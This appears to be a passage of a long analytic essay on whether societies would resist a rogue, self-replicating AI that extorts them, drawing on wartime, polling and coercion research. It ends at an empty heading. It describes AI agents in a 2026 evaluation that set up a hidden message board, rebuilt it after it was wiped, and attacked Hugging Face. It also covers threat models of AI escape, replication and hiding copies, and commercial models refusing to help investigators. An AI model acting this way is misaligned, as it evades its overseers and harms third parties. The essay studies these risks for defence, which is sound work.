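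The big rallies in Germany and Australia during the pandemic hardly depended on a promise to punish China, though some politicians blamed it. Other leaders treated the virus itself as an enemy. Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were at war, and Trump called himself a wartime president, but a country cannot punish a virus. The German and Australian governments offered ways to limit the damage, including tests, border closures, hospital beds and money for people who could not work. In coercion theory, this is closer to denial than to punishment. A president facing a rogue AI could offer the same sort of help, with generators and paper prescriptions in place of ventilators.

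The pandemic also offers evidence about endurance. Anna Petherick and colleagues analysed surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020. They found that mask-wearing, a light burden, kept rising. Physical distancing, a heavy one, declined, though the decline slowed with time. People got tired but did not simply give up. In the United States, many people kept avoiding crowds for months after Trump's rally in approval had ended, so the effort did not depend on his popularity.

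None of this shows that people would refuse a deal, since a virus cannot offer one. If the world could have ended the pandemic in April 2020 by giving something up, for example some of its computers, a great many people would have thought it worth doing.

### London under the V-2

The V-2 rocket is a different test, because Londoners could not stop the enemy's weapon. The first reached the city on 8 September 1944, the day after Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of countermeasures against flying bombs, told reporters that the battle of London was over except possibly for a few last shots. The V-2 travelled faster than sound, so people could not hear it coming, and no gun or aircraft could shoot it down. German crews fired from mobile launchers, many in the streets and woods around The Hague, and then drove away.

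More than a thousand V-2 rockets had landed in England by late March 1945, about half of them in the London area, and they killed about 2,700 people. Allied aircraft hunted for the launchers with little success. On 3 March 1945, British bombers trying to hit launch areas in The Hague struck a residential district by mistake and killed about 500 Dutch civilians. A government trying to destroy an AI on servers that also run hospitals would also risk killing civilians.

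For two months the British government said nothing in public about the rockets, partly to avoid telling the Germans where the rockets were landing. Londoners heard rumours of exploding gas mains and joked about flying gas pipes. Winston Churchill confirmed the rocket attacks on 10 November. Most people had worked out the source well before then. This is much what the research on unclaimed attacks would predict, but Britain was already at war with Germany, so people hardly needed anger to find a suspect.

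The record of Londoners' morale under the V-2 rockets is mixed, but work went on and no movement for a negotiated peace appeared. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, had warned his colleagues in the summer of 1944 that after five years of war people were less able to stand bombing than they had been in 1940. George Orwell wrote in December that Londoners complained about the lack of warning and had begun to speak fondly of the V-1, the slower flying bomb, because it gave them time to get under a table. But many people who had left during the V-1 attacks came back while the rockets were still falling, although the government had asked them to stay away. The evidence is thinner for the worst period, because the Ministry of Information stopped its regular reports on public feeling at the end of 1944, before the heaviest bombardment.

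Defenders could see, hear and shoot down the V-1, and they destroyed thousands. Even so, more than a million people left London in the summer of 1944. If resolve depended mainly on being able to stop the weapon, the V-2, which could not be intercepted, should have driven people out faster. But the V-1 campaign killed about 6,000 people in a few months, more than twice as many as the V-2 killed in almost seven, so Londoners may have been responding to the level of danger.

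The Allied advance probably explains much of their endurance. By September 1944 the Allies had taken Paris and Brussels, and people could expect soldiers to overrun the launch sites eventually, which is how the attacks ended. The failure at Arnhem in September and the German offensive in the Ardennes in December delayed that end without producing any visible demand for peace, so hope of a quick victory cannot have been essential, though hope of eventual victory may have been.

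The bigger limitation of the V-2 case is that the Allies could still hit Germany. They could not reach the launchers, but their bombers were destroying German cities throughout the campaign. Londoners also saw no use in giving in, because Germany had not offered to stop the rockets in return. The V-2 is good evidence that people can endure a weapon they cannot intercept, but not that they would endure one whose sender was safe from them.

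Wartime Germany offers a partial test of whether resolve depends on hitting back. The V in V-2 stood for *Vergeltung*, or retaliation, and Nazi propaganda had promised Germans that the weapons would avenge the bombing of their cities. The regime evidently believed its people needed to see Britain hit. The weapons disappointed them, and Germany fought on until May 1945. But the regime was executing people for defeatism, so continued obedience is a poor measure of what Germans would have chosen freely.

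### Refusing when refusal hurts nobody else

A rally effect does not require a target. Large rallies formed around governments in the early months of the pandemic, even though there was nobody to punish. A hated enemy may still make a rally bigger and more warlike.

Resolve is harder to judge, because neither the virus nor the V-2 came with an offer to accept or refuse. A laboratory game can test whether people refuse an unfair offer when they can't punish whoever made it. In the standard ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything, so refusing also punishes a greedy proposer. In 2009, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues compared this with a version in which the proposer keeps the money whatever happens, and a player who refuses loses only his own share. Between 60% and 70% rejected unfair offers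 in the standard game, and 30% to 40% still did when the proposer kept the money. That lower rate was similar even if the proposer would never learn of the refusal.

The game tests whether people still refuse when they can't hit back, though losing a few dollars on principle is very different from losing heat in January. Taking away the ability to hit back roughly halved the number of people who refused, but a substantial minority still did, which puts the result between the optimistic and pessimistic views. In a democracy, a fall of that size could turn a majority for resistance into a majority for settlement.

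People might be even less likely to refuse an attacker's demands if the attacker is a machine. Alan Sanfey and colleagues found in 2003 that people accepted unfair offers from a computer more often than the same offers from a person, presumably because they did not feel insulted. But that computer had no aims and wrote no letters, so people might resent an AI extortionist more.

Refusal in the January scenario would also serve a practical purpose, unlike in Yamagishi's game, because it can deprive the AI of copies and weaken its next threat. People can hold out without seeing an enemy suffer, but holding out would probably be much harder if they came to believe that nothing they did affected the outcome.

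## Does resolve need a plausible path to victory?

People who cannot hurt an attacker might still hold out if they expect to win in the end. Political scientists have studied the effect of that expectation mainly in American wars abroad, asking whether the public accepts more military deaths when it thinks the war will succeed.

### Expected success in Iraq

*Success Matters* (Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver, 2006) uses the Iraq war to argue that Americans' tolerance for deaths in a war depends on whether they think the war is right and whether they think it will succeed. In this account, each belief changes the effect of the other, but expected success matters more. This explanation differs from the standard view of earlier decades, which came from John Mueller's finding that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as American deaths mounted.

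*Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (Klarevas, Gelpi and Reifler, 2006), a published exchange with a critic, contains much of their evidence. The researchers compared George W. Bush's approval rating with total American deaths from March 2003 to October 2004. During the invasion, approval rose despite the deaths. During the occupation, as an insurgency grew, approval fell steadily as deaths increased. After the United States handed sovereignty to an Iraqi government, soldiers kept dying at the same rate, but approval stayed at about 50%. The researchers concluded that deaths lower a president's approval mainly when people see little progress.

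Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler also asked people directly how many deaths they would accept. In October 2003, when about 300 Americans had died, 15% would accept no more deaths and another 24% would accept no more than 500. In all the surveys, between a quarter and a third would accept at least 5,000. Expected success was the best predictor of how many deaths people would tolerate. The same team's *Iraq the Vote* found that the belief that the war had been right mattered more than expected success to how people voted in the 2004 election. A voter could likewise punish a president for letting an AI escape and still want to hold out against it.

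Louis Klarevas, a political scientist at New York University, objected that by 2006 most Americans expected to win in Iraq and opposed the war anyway. That June, 54% told NBC and the *Wall Street Journal* that American involvement would eventually succeed, while about 60% in other polls disapproved of how Bush was handling the war. Klarevas argued that people consider the cause and the sacrifices it requires. Americans accepted hundreds of thousands of deaths in World War II, but only a few dozen in Somalia, where the cause seemed weak.

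Gelpi and Reifler replied that their theory is about changes over time. Between October 2004 and June 2006, the share of Americans expecting success fell by about 10 points and disapproval rose by about 10. But American deaths also rose two and a half times over the same period, so these trends cannot show whether disapproval rose because of falling expectations or rising deaths. Their more useful reply was that in June 2006, only 47% wanted the troops home as soon as possible, while 50% wanted them to stay until Iraq was stable. Half the public still had the resolve to continue the war after Bush had lost most of his approval on it.

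### Do people hold out because they expect to win?

Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, suspected that the researchers had cause and effect reversed. People who already support a war may say it will succeed, often because politicians they trust say so. Expected success would then be another measure of support, which would explain why the two go together.

Mystery Pollster, a blog about opinion polls, described this dispute in December 2005 and sided with Berinsky. In one survey, confidence in success in Iraq ranged from 37% to 64% depending on how the question defined success. David Moore of Gallup thought vague questions about success mostly measured people's general opinion of the war. If so, few people have a firm estimate of the chance of winning.

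Gelpi replied in the blog's comments that his team's statistical model, which allowed for influence in both directions, indicated that expected success affected tolerance for deaths. They had also separately analysed Republicans, Democrats, people who approved of Bush, and people who disapproved of him, and expected success had the largest effect in every group. This explanation fitted best among people who disapproved of Bush, which is hard to explain if they were only repeating his claims. Berinsky pointed out that such models depend heavily on researchers' assumptions. Both men agreed that experiments would be a better test.

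If Gelpi is right, the president in the January scenario needs real progress, such as a region where power comes back and stays on. If Berinsky is right, unity among politicians could keep people hopeful and resolved for some time without much progress, but a few prominent senators could undo this by calling the fight hopeless.

The Bush administration ran something like a test of this idea. Peter Feaver, the third member of the team, joined the National Security Council staff and helped draft the strategy behind a speech in late 2005 that emphasized victory. Gelpi wrote at the time that their results did not mean Bush could rally the public just by saying "victory." The following spring, about 60% of Americans still disapproved of his handling of the war. A president facing a rogue AI should probably expect no more from a speech that promised victory without any sign of it.

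### Korea and Vietnam

Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, tested deaths, the prospect of victory and cues from party leaders on the two wars that Mueller had studied. They saw a basic problem with his use of a running total of deaths. Such a total can only go up, so it will match anything else that changes steadily over time, whether or not deaths caused the change.

Pollsters had also asked about the wars irregularly, leaving readings of support for only 27 of 41 months of the Korean War and 53 of 79 months of the Vietnam War. Sidman and Norpoth filled the gaps with a Kalman filter, which forecasts the missing months from the available ones. They then allowed for two shocks, China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950 and the Tet Offensive of January 1968, when communist forces attacked across South Vietnam.

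Support for the Korean War fell from 63% in September 1950 to 39% in December. On Mueller's approach, the deaths in those months should have lowered it only from 52% to 47%. Once the model included China's entry, deaths had no detectable effect, though the margin of error was too wide to rule one out. Support for the Vietnam War was the same in November 1967 as three years earlier, despite heavy fighting. American and South Vietnamese forces beat back the Tet attacks, but the offensive still lowered support for the war by about 14 points in the long run, while deaths had a small effect at most.

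In a Gallup poll from February 1968, after the Tet Offensive began, about seven in ten Americans who thought the United States was making progress in Vietnam supported the war, compared with two in ten of those who thought it was losing ground. Democrats, whose party held the White House, split in much the same way as Republicans, which counts against the idea that people simply follow their own party. But a single poll cannot show whether pessimism reduced support or opposition to the war made people pessimistic. The drop in support after Tet is better evidence that pessimism reduced it, because an outside event came first. However, Lyndon Johnson changed his strategy soon afterwards, so Americans were reacting to what their leaders did as well as to events on the battlefield.

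The Korean survey is even weaker evidence about victory. No pollster had asked about the prospect of winning, so Sidman and Norpoth used a question about whether people sided with Harry Truman, who would settle for a stalemate, or General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to widen the war and win it. Among people who sided with Truman, 70% thought it had been right to enter the war, against 45% of those who sided with MacArthur. But MacArthur's supporters still wanted to fight, and throughout the war more Americans wanted stronger action than wanted to pull out. If people lost faith in deleting the AI's copies one by one, some would want to settle, but many might demand that the government shut down every data centre that could be hosting it.

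### Wars that people could leave

Americans could end their losses in Iraq or Vietnam by bringing the soldiers home, but the victims of the January attack would have nowhere to withdraw to. A settlement would leave the AI running on computers in their own country, perhaps on more of them than before. They would therefore have a stronger answer to Klarevas's question about the cause than Americans had in Iraq, and would probably accept greater losses. However, most Americans suffered little personally from the war in Iraq, while a blackout in January would affect almost every household.

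Ukraine is a closer comparison, because Russian missiles and drones have hit homes and power stations there. Gallup found in 2022 that 73% of Ukrainians wanted to fight until victory. By July 2025 only 24% did, and 69% wanted to negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. Exhaustion and doubts about American aid had grown along with doubts about victory, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the change. But people who give up on victory can still refuse the attacker's demands. Surveys by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology in 2025 found large majorities against accepting Russia's terms. If a poll found that most Americans favoured talks with the AI after six weeks without reliable power, it would not show which terms they would accept.

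### When the attacker makes resistance look useless

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), his study of more than thirty air campaigns, Robert Pape describes the decision of the country under attack with a short formula:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

R is the value to a country of continuing to resist. B is what the country hopes to keep by resisting, p(B) is the chance that it will succeed, C is the cost of resisting, and p(C) is the chance of suffering that cost. The country concedes when R falls below zero. Punishment is meant to raise the costs, and denial is meant to lower p(B).

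Pape gives several reasons why punishing civilians so seldom works. People will bear heavy losses for something they value highly, governments can evacuate cities and ration food, and bombing tends to make civilians angrier with the attacker than with their own leaders. He finds that denial worked much better. In his account, Japan surrendered in 1945 mainly because the blockade and the Soviet invasion of Manchuria had ruined its plan for defending the home islands, rather than because its cities had been destroyed. Many historians disagree and give the atomic bombs more weight.

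An AI whose copies kept coming back would use denial as well as punishment. The blackouts would hurt people, while each failed attempt to remove the AI would lower their estimate of p(B). Most famous cases of civilian defiance, including London in 1940, involved punishment of people who still had some hope of winning, so they are much weaker evidence about people who have lost it. The Netherlands gave in on 14 May 1940, when its army was already close to defeat. German bombers had killed more than 800 people in Rotterdam that day, and the Germans threatened to do the same to Utrecht. Britain suffered far worse bombing over the following year without surrendering, but it still had a navy, an air force and the Channel.

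People may resist an AI more than this comparison implies. Pape also found that governments almost never surrender their homeland, even when they face defeat, and that they usually hold out longer than his formula suggests. An AI that demanded computers would be asking for less than territory, but people could come to see handing them over as close to surrender if doing so left the AI free to grow.

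The AI's demand that governments stop deleting its copies also undermines its own use of denial, because the demand is evidence that the deletions do some damage. If they made no difference, the AI would have little reason to threaten water-treatment plants to stop the deletions. A president who explained this clearly could raise people's estimate of p(B), at least until engineers had a better estimate.

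### German civilians, 1943–45

German civilians kept working under far heavier bombing than London's, long after many of them had stopped expecting victory. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which interviewed more than 3,000 of them in the summer of 1945, found that bombing had left people tired, apathetic and less willing to trust their leaders, but that they had kept working efficiently for as long as they had factories to work in. Each increase in the bombing of a city lowered morale by less than the one before.

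Germans were hardly free to give in, since they risked being sent to a camp for stopping work or executed for defeatism, so their endurance may not show that resolve can last without a path to victory. From January 1943, the Allies also demanded unconditional surrender from the whole country, so individual Germans had no deal they could accept to stop the bombing.

Some Germans did get a choice in the spring of 1945, when Allied armies reached their towns. In the west, many people hung white sheets from their windows, although the SS shot people for doing so. In the east, where people expected murder and rape from the Red Army, with good reason, millions fled and soldiers kept fighting partly to cover their escape. Germans on both fronts could see that the war was lost, but they expected different treatment from the victors. The fighting also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the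 effect of those expectations, but it suggests that people with no hope of winning give in much more readily to an enemy they trust.

### The Warsaw Ghetto

In the summer of 1942, German forces and their helpers took about 265,000 Jews from the Warsaw Ghetto to the death camp at Treblinka. They said they were resettling people in the east to work, and for a time they offered three kilograms of bread and one of jam to anyone who reported voluntarily. Thousands of starving people came, some believing the promise and others too hungry to refuse the food.

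By the autumn, the people still in the ghetto knew what happened at Treblinka. When German troops returned in January 1943 to deport more people, a small number of fighters attacked them, and the deportation stopped after a few days. Many in the ghetto concluded that resistance had stopped it. They dug bunkers and became more willing to support the fighters. On 19 April the Germans came to empty the ghetto. About 700 poorly armed fighters held out for nearly a month, until the Germans had burned the district building by building.

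The fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto did not expect to win. Marek Edelman, one of their commanders, later said that they had fought so that the Germans would not decide alone when and where they died. Resolve can therefore exist without any path to victory, at least where people know that compliance means death. The same people had resisted very little earlier, when many still half believed the Germans' promise of work. Their military prospects were hopeless both times, and the biggest change was in how far they believed the Germans.

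An AI that made the January demand, asking for computers and otherwise leaving people alone, would give them a much easier way out than the prisoners at Treblinka had. Few people would fight to the death to deny it the computers. That could change if people came to believe the AI would eventually kill them anyway.

### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation brings together hope of victory and belief in the attacker's promise. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

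Suppose the AI threatens a harm of size H. Resisting costs c whatever happens, and there is a probability p that it ends the threat before the AI carries it out. Complying means paying the cost of the demand, D, after which the AI keeps its promise with probability q. The expected costs are:

- Resisting: c + (1 − p)H
- Complying: D + (1 − q)H

Resisting is the better choice when it costs less, which simplifies to D − c > (q − p)H.

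Suppose the threatened harm is 100, the demand is 30, the loss from resisting is 10, and resistance has a 0.1 chance of working. People who resist then lose 10 + 90 = 100 on average. People who comply lose 30, plus 100 times the chance that the AI breaks its promise to withhold the harm. They should resist if they think the AI has less than a 0.3 chance of keeping its promise, and comply if they think the chance is higher. Even if resistance could never work, they should resist if they think that chance is below 0.2.

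If the loss from resisting is 40 instead of 10, resisting is never the better choice. Even if the AI were certain to break its promise, losses would total 130 either way. The loss from resisting could easily reach 40 if hospitals, shops and banks cannot run without the systems under attack.

| Chance that resistance works | Resist if c = 10 and the AI's chance of keeping its word is | Resist if c = 25 and the chance is | Resist if c = 40 and the chance is |
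|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.2 | below 0.05 | never better |
| 0.1 | below 0.3 | below 0.15 | never better |
| 0.5 | below 0.7 | below 0.55 | below 0.4 |

The condition depends only on the difference between q and p, so lowering people's trust in the AI's promise by 0.1 strengthens the case for resistance as much as raising their hope of victory by 0.1. A government that cannot offer better odds of victory can therefore still strengthen that case by showing that the AI has broken its word.

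The size of the threat changes which beliefs matter. Suppose the AI threatened a harm of 1,000, perhaps with a biological weapon, with everything else unchanged. People should then resist only if they thought the chance of the AI keeping its promise was below 0.12. At that size, what people lose by resisting or complying hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether resistance is more likely to work than the AI is to keep its promise.

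Giving in may also invite another demand. If each settlement has an even chance of leading to another demand of the same size, the expected cost of complying with every demand is 60 instead of 30. In the original example, people should then resist unless the AI has at least a 0.6 chance of keeping its word. Even when resisting costs 40, they should resist if that chance is below 0.3. The optimistic argument that giving in makes the next demand harder to refuse depends on this added cost, which could outweigh quite severe hardship.

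### Could people believe the AI?

An attacker that nobody can punish will find it hard to make a believable promise. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because others can then rely on its contracts. A state that breaks a ceasefire risks retaliation, but a distributed AI that accepted computers in exchange for sparing the water plants, then shut the plants down anyway, would risk very little if governments had no way to hurt it.

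People therefore have less trust in an attacker they cannot reach, as well as less hope that resistance will work. Suppose an attacker within reach would have a 0.5 chance of keeping its word, and resistance would have a 0.4 chance of working. If being out of reach lowered both chances by 0.3, to 0.2 and 0.1, the difference would still be 0.1 and the choice would not change. The pessimistic answer leaves out the loss of trust, so it overstates the likelihood of surrender.

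The AI might still keep its word if it expected to make further deals. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and sell the key, depend on a reputation for handing it over, though the results are often disappointing. Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom and received a working decryption tool, but the tool was so slow that the company relied partly on its own backups. An AI could build trust in small steps, such as by restoring hospital records in one state on the day it had promised. Each kept promise would make a settlement more attractive, which is one reason governments should be wary of small exchanges.

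Another problem is that the copy of the AI that signs an agreement may not control the other copies. In 2024 Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, paid a $22 million ransom to a gang called BlackCat. The gang disappeared without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. The partner apparently still had the stolen data, and a different gang soon demanded payment for it. Copies of a single AI might cooperate better than criminals do, but people would have no easy way to check. A copy that had changed over time, or that had not heard about the agreement, could still carry out the threat.

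The AI would have similar doubts about people. A government could agree to leave the AI's copies alone while secretly preparing to delete them all, and most voters would probably approve. An AI that expected this would want to keep its access to the water plants as insurance. But as long as it kept that access, people would have good reason to think it might attack the plants.

### What would count as winning?

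People can judge the chance of victory only if they know roughly what victory would be. Eradication, meaning the removal of every copy, is the clearest goal and probably the hardest to achieve. It would also be difficult to confirm, since a single hidden copy might start again. If a government promised eradication, each copy that turned up would be a small victory for the AI.

Containment is a more modest goal, under which copies of the AI could survive but without enough computers or access to threaten a water supply. Most countries treat piracy and organised crime this way, and few people think those countries have surrendered to either. Some of the threat would remain, though, and people would have to live with the possibility of another attack.

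They could also try to outlast the AI by keeping essential services going with older equipment until its money or servers ran out, or until they found a better option. London outlasted the V-2 in this sense, though the attacks ended mainly because soldiers advanced on the launch sites. Defenders can outlast an attacker without defeating it outright, but they need a reason to believe that their chances will improve with time. If the AI grew stronger every week, waiting would lower their chance of success and add to the harm they suffered.

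The choice between these aims could change public confidence considerably, judging by the range from 37% to 64% on Iraq. A modest aim with visible progress, such as ten cities whose water plants no longer depend on any network, would be easier to believe than a promise to delete the AI. Whether engineers could achieve any of these aims is a separate question.

### What the calculation leaves out

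The model treats a country as one person, but resisting would harm a dialysis patient far more than a healthy farmer with a generator, and each would have a vote. It also leaves out that one person's refusal hardly changes the outcome. A purely self-interested person might want everyone else to hold out while they paid the AI to turn their own heating back on.

Anger could push people towards resistance by making them overestimate their chances, since angry people tend to feel more in control. It could also make compliance more painful, as it did for the players in Yamagishi's game who gave up money rather than accept an unfair offer. Duty works similarly. A technician may stay at a water plant through the night because the other technicians are there, without ever having estimated the chance of winning.

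The model can include such motives only as part of D, which represents how bad it is to give in. Warsaw is the extreme case because neither resistance nor compliance offered any chance of survival. That makes p and q both zero, so the threatened harm cancels out and the condition becomes D > c, meaning that people find submission worse than fighting. The fighters in the ghetto did, but a calculation of expected harm cannot predict how many Americans would feel the same about an AI's demand for computers.

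## Can a distributed AI be located, destroyed or punished?

Whether people can succeed against a distributed AI depends on whether they are trying to locate, destroy or punish it. The pessimistic answer assumes that they can do none of these, so anyone who hopes to beat the AI is mistaken. Engineers might find copies easily but never be sure they had found them all. A government that could delete most of the copies might still be unable to make the AI behave by threatening it.

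### RAND's three last resorts

The most direct study is Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), from RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The AI he considers is much stronger than the one in the January scenario. It threatens human life on a large scale and can keep itself running without human maintenance.

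The most drastic measure is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires and circuits below. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin many small components. But a single warhead produces a pulse near that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Kentucky. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

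He lists four assumptions that would all have to hold.

1. The pulse would disable the equipment the AI depends on. A windowless building with metal siding weakens it tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Nobody could find out without setting off a real pulse.
2. The United States would have enough suitable warheads, and missiles to carry them.
3. The pulse would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with backups and shielded machines could recover while its opponents had no electricity.
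4. Other nuclear powers would not retaliate, although the detonations would look to them exactly like a first strike.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially if the pulse had to cover the whole world. In the January scenario the option makes no sense, because the government would be destroying the electricity grid to stop an AI that had shut down part of it.

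He also considers shutting down the internet to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. One way would be to make the largest network operators stop directing traffic to each other. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Another target is the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers. Nine are headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so shutting down the servers would be easier to arrange. Most lookups would fail about a day after the shutdown. But the directory exists mainly because people find names easier than numbers, and a capable AI could store the numbers.

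Cutting physical connections would be harder to get around. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 sites, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest sites and some important groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites, private networks and connections within countries would still carry some of it. None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI. Engineers would still have to remove it, and they would have to organise that work while they, hospitals and shops were all without the internet.

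The remaining option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. They would have to adapt quickly enough to survive its countermeasures, and ideally they would have an off switch, although the rogue AI might find it and use it against them. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It might need as much independence as its target to succeed, and people could then lose control of it too. Its main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could find.

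Vermeer finds this last option the most likely of the three to work but highly speculative, and he concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. This partly supports the pessimists. However, he deliberately left out deterrence, persuasion and more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, all of which he expects to be critical to any real response. He also thinks countries that had planned together beforehand would have better options. His paper is therefore good evidence that the United States could not remove such an AI alone and overnight, but weaker evidence about the January scenario, where many governments have weeks to act and engineers are already deleting copies by the thousand.

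### Unplugging everything

A group of AI researchers and former officials tried the international approach in a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story about the arrival of superintelligence. David Krueger, an AI researcher who took part, recalls that the AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss. The players agreed to shut down AI around the world and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most players thought that the AI would find a way to rebuild its power and that they had lost.

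This was a prediction, since the players did not play out the AI's return, and people who attend such exercises may already think superintelligence very hard to beat. The players also gave the AI months to hide. Krueger draws another lesson, that by unplugging everything the players also switched off the systems that might have competed with the rogue one. They had at least contained the AI for a time, because an AI hiding on a few computers would have far less power to cause blackouts than one running in thirty countries.

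### The machines have addresses

One reason to think a distributed AI could be located or destroyed is that software has to run somewhere. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation and physics. A large model, for example, needs specialised chips, electricity and people to repair the equipment.

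An AI with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, needs about a terabyte of fast memory if each parameter takes up one byte. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the model would fill a server with eight of them. That server draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as eight average American homes. One server can run many instances of the model at once, so a few hundred sites could support a very large number of agents, and investigators would have only those sites to find.

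Most of these machines belong to companies that bill customers, keep records and can lock them out. Governments could help by keeping inventories of advanced chips and requiring cloud companies to check who is renting them. If an AI steals computing power instead of renting it, it slows its victims' work and raises their electricity bills, which gives them reasons to investigate.

But the machines may not have to be so conspicuous. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes argued in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) that rogue agents could earn money through fraud, use it to buy or rent chips, and spread the chips over many small hidden sites. Capable models are also getting easier to run. Hugging Face investigated the July attack with an openly available model, and a reader of its account commented that the same model would run on four of Nvidia's small desktop machines. If that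 is right, a fairly capable AI could run on hardware that fits in a cupboard.

However, engineers do not need to find every copy at once. Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak is growing by how many other people each patient infects. The same reasoning works here if R is the average number of new copies that a copy makes before someone deletes it. When R is below one, the number of copies falls even though new ones keep appearing.

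Suppose each copy makes another every ten days on average, and engineers take an average of five days to find and delete one. Each copy then makes an average of 0.5 new copies before it is deleted (R = 0.5), and a population of 10,000 falls to about 500 in a month and about 25 in two months. If engineers take fifteen days, R is 1.5 and the 10,000 copies become about 27,000 in a month. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how faster detection could turn a losing campaign into a winning one without a new weapon. The count of deleted copies would be a poor measure of progress, because engineers could delete thousands a week whether the population was shrinking or growing.

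This calculation covers only running copies. The model's weights, the file that contains its parameters, can also be stored on an ordinary disk that uses almost no power and attracts no attention. A stored file can't attack a water plant, but someone or something could start the model again years later, so containment looks much more achievable than eradication.

### Tracing the July attackers

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available test of how quickly people can trace an AI attacker. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own nine days after they entered the production systems.

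*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to isolate them from each other, but the paper reports that about 1,200 shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to the blogger Philipp Dubach, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July.

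Hugging Face could tell very early that it was dealing with AI, but it could not tell whose AI it was. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company blamed an autonomous system of agents and said it did not know which model was behind it. Investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from.

OpenAI did not suspect itself either. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its own network. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found in that investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach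 of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after the original notice.

Nine days is very fast compared with the years investigators needed to identify the anthrax suspect or the Unabomber. But the attackers belonged to OpenAI, which kept records and came forward. Hugging Face had not identified the model on its own, and if an AI had escaped its developer months earlier, there might be nobody with records who could come forward. However, the January AI wants governments to know what it is, and its developer could probably compare the AI's messages and methods with those of the developer's own models.

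The attack was also unusually easy to contain. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, had already stopped because their evaluation runs had ended. Activity then dropped sharply. OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs on 19 July and later locked away the weights of the main model involved. It could do this because the agents were running on its own computers, so nobody had to search for them elsewhere.

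OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier events at the company that are less reassuring. In late May, a team there had noticed agents leaving each other messages, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much this mattered. Their repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board. The agents had a new one by 8 July, and within hours more than 50 of them were using it. Removing an AI's tools without understanding what it does with them may therefore achieve little.

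The investigation also showed that defenders may need AI. Hugging Face used it to detect the intrusion and sort through the records, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety rules could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one, so the company switched to an openly available model on its own machines. This supports Krueger's worry about switching off every AI at once, since a government that did so would also lose its fastest way to investigate the attack.

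### Copying itself and staying alive

The July agents were trying to pass an evaluation, so their success is weak evidence about whether an AI could set up copies of itself and keep them running. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied this more directly. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, divide self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computers, obtaining the model's own weights, starting copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running.

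The Institute tried five models on 20 groups of tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent servers and write programs that spread. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The Institute concluded that none of the five was yet a credible threat. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

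These results are old for this field, and models at the end of 2026 would very likely do better. But the tests took place in controlled settings where nobody was hunting the copies, so for the calculation above they provide evidence about how fast an AI could make new copies and almost none about how long each would survive.

An AI also needs its own weights to copy itself, and this is probably the easiest stage to defend because the developer controls where the weights are first stored. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the security around model weights, though it would be too late for that in the January scenario.

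### Off switches

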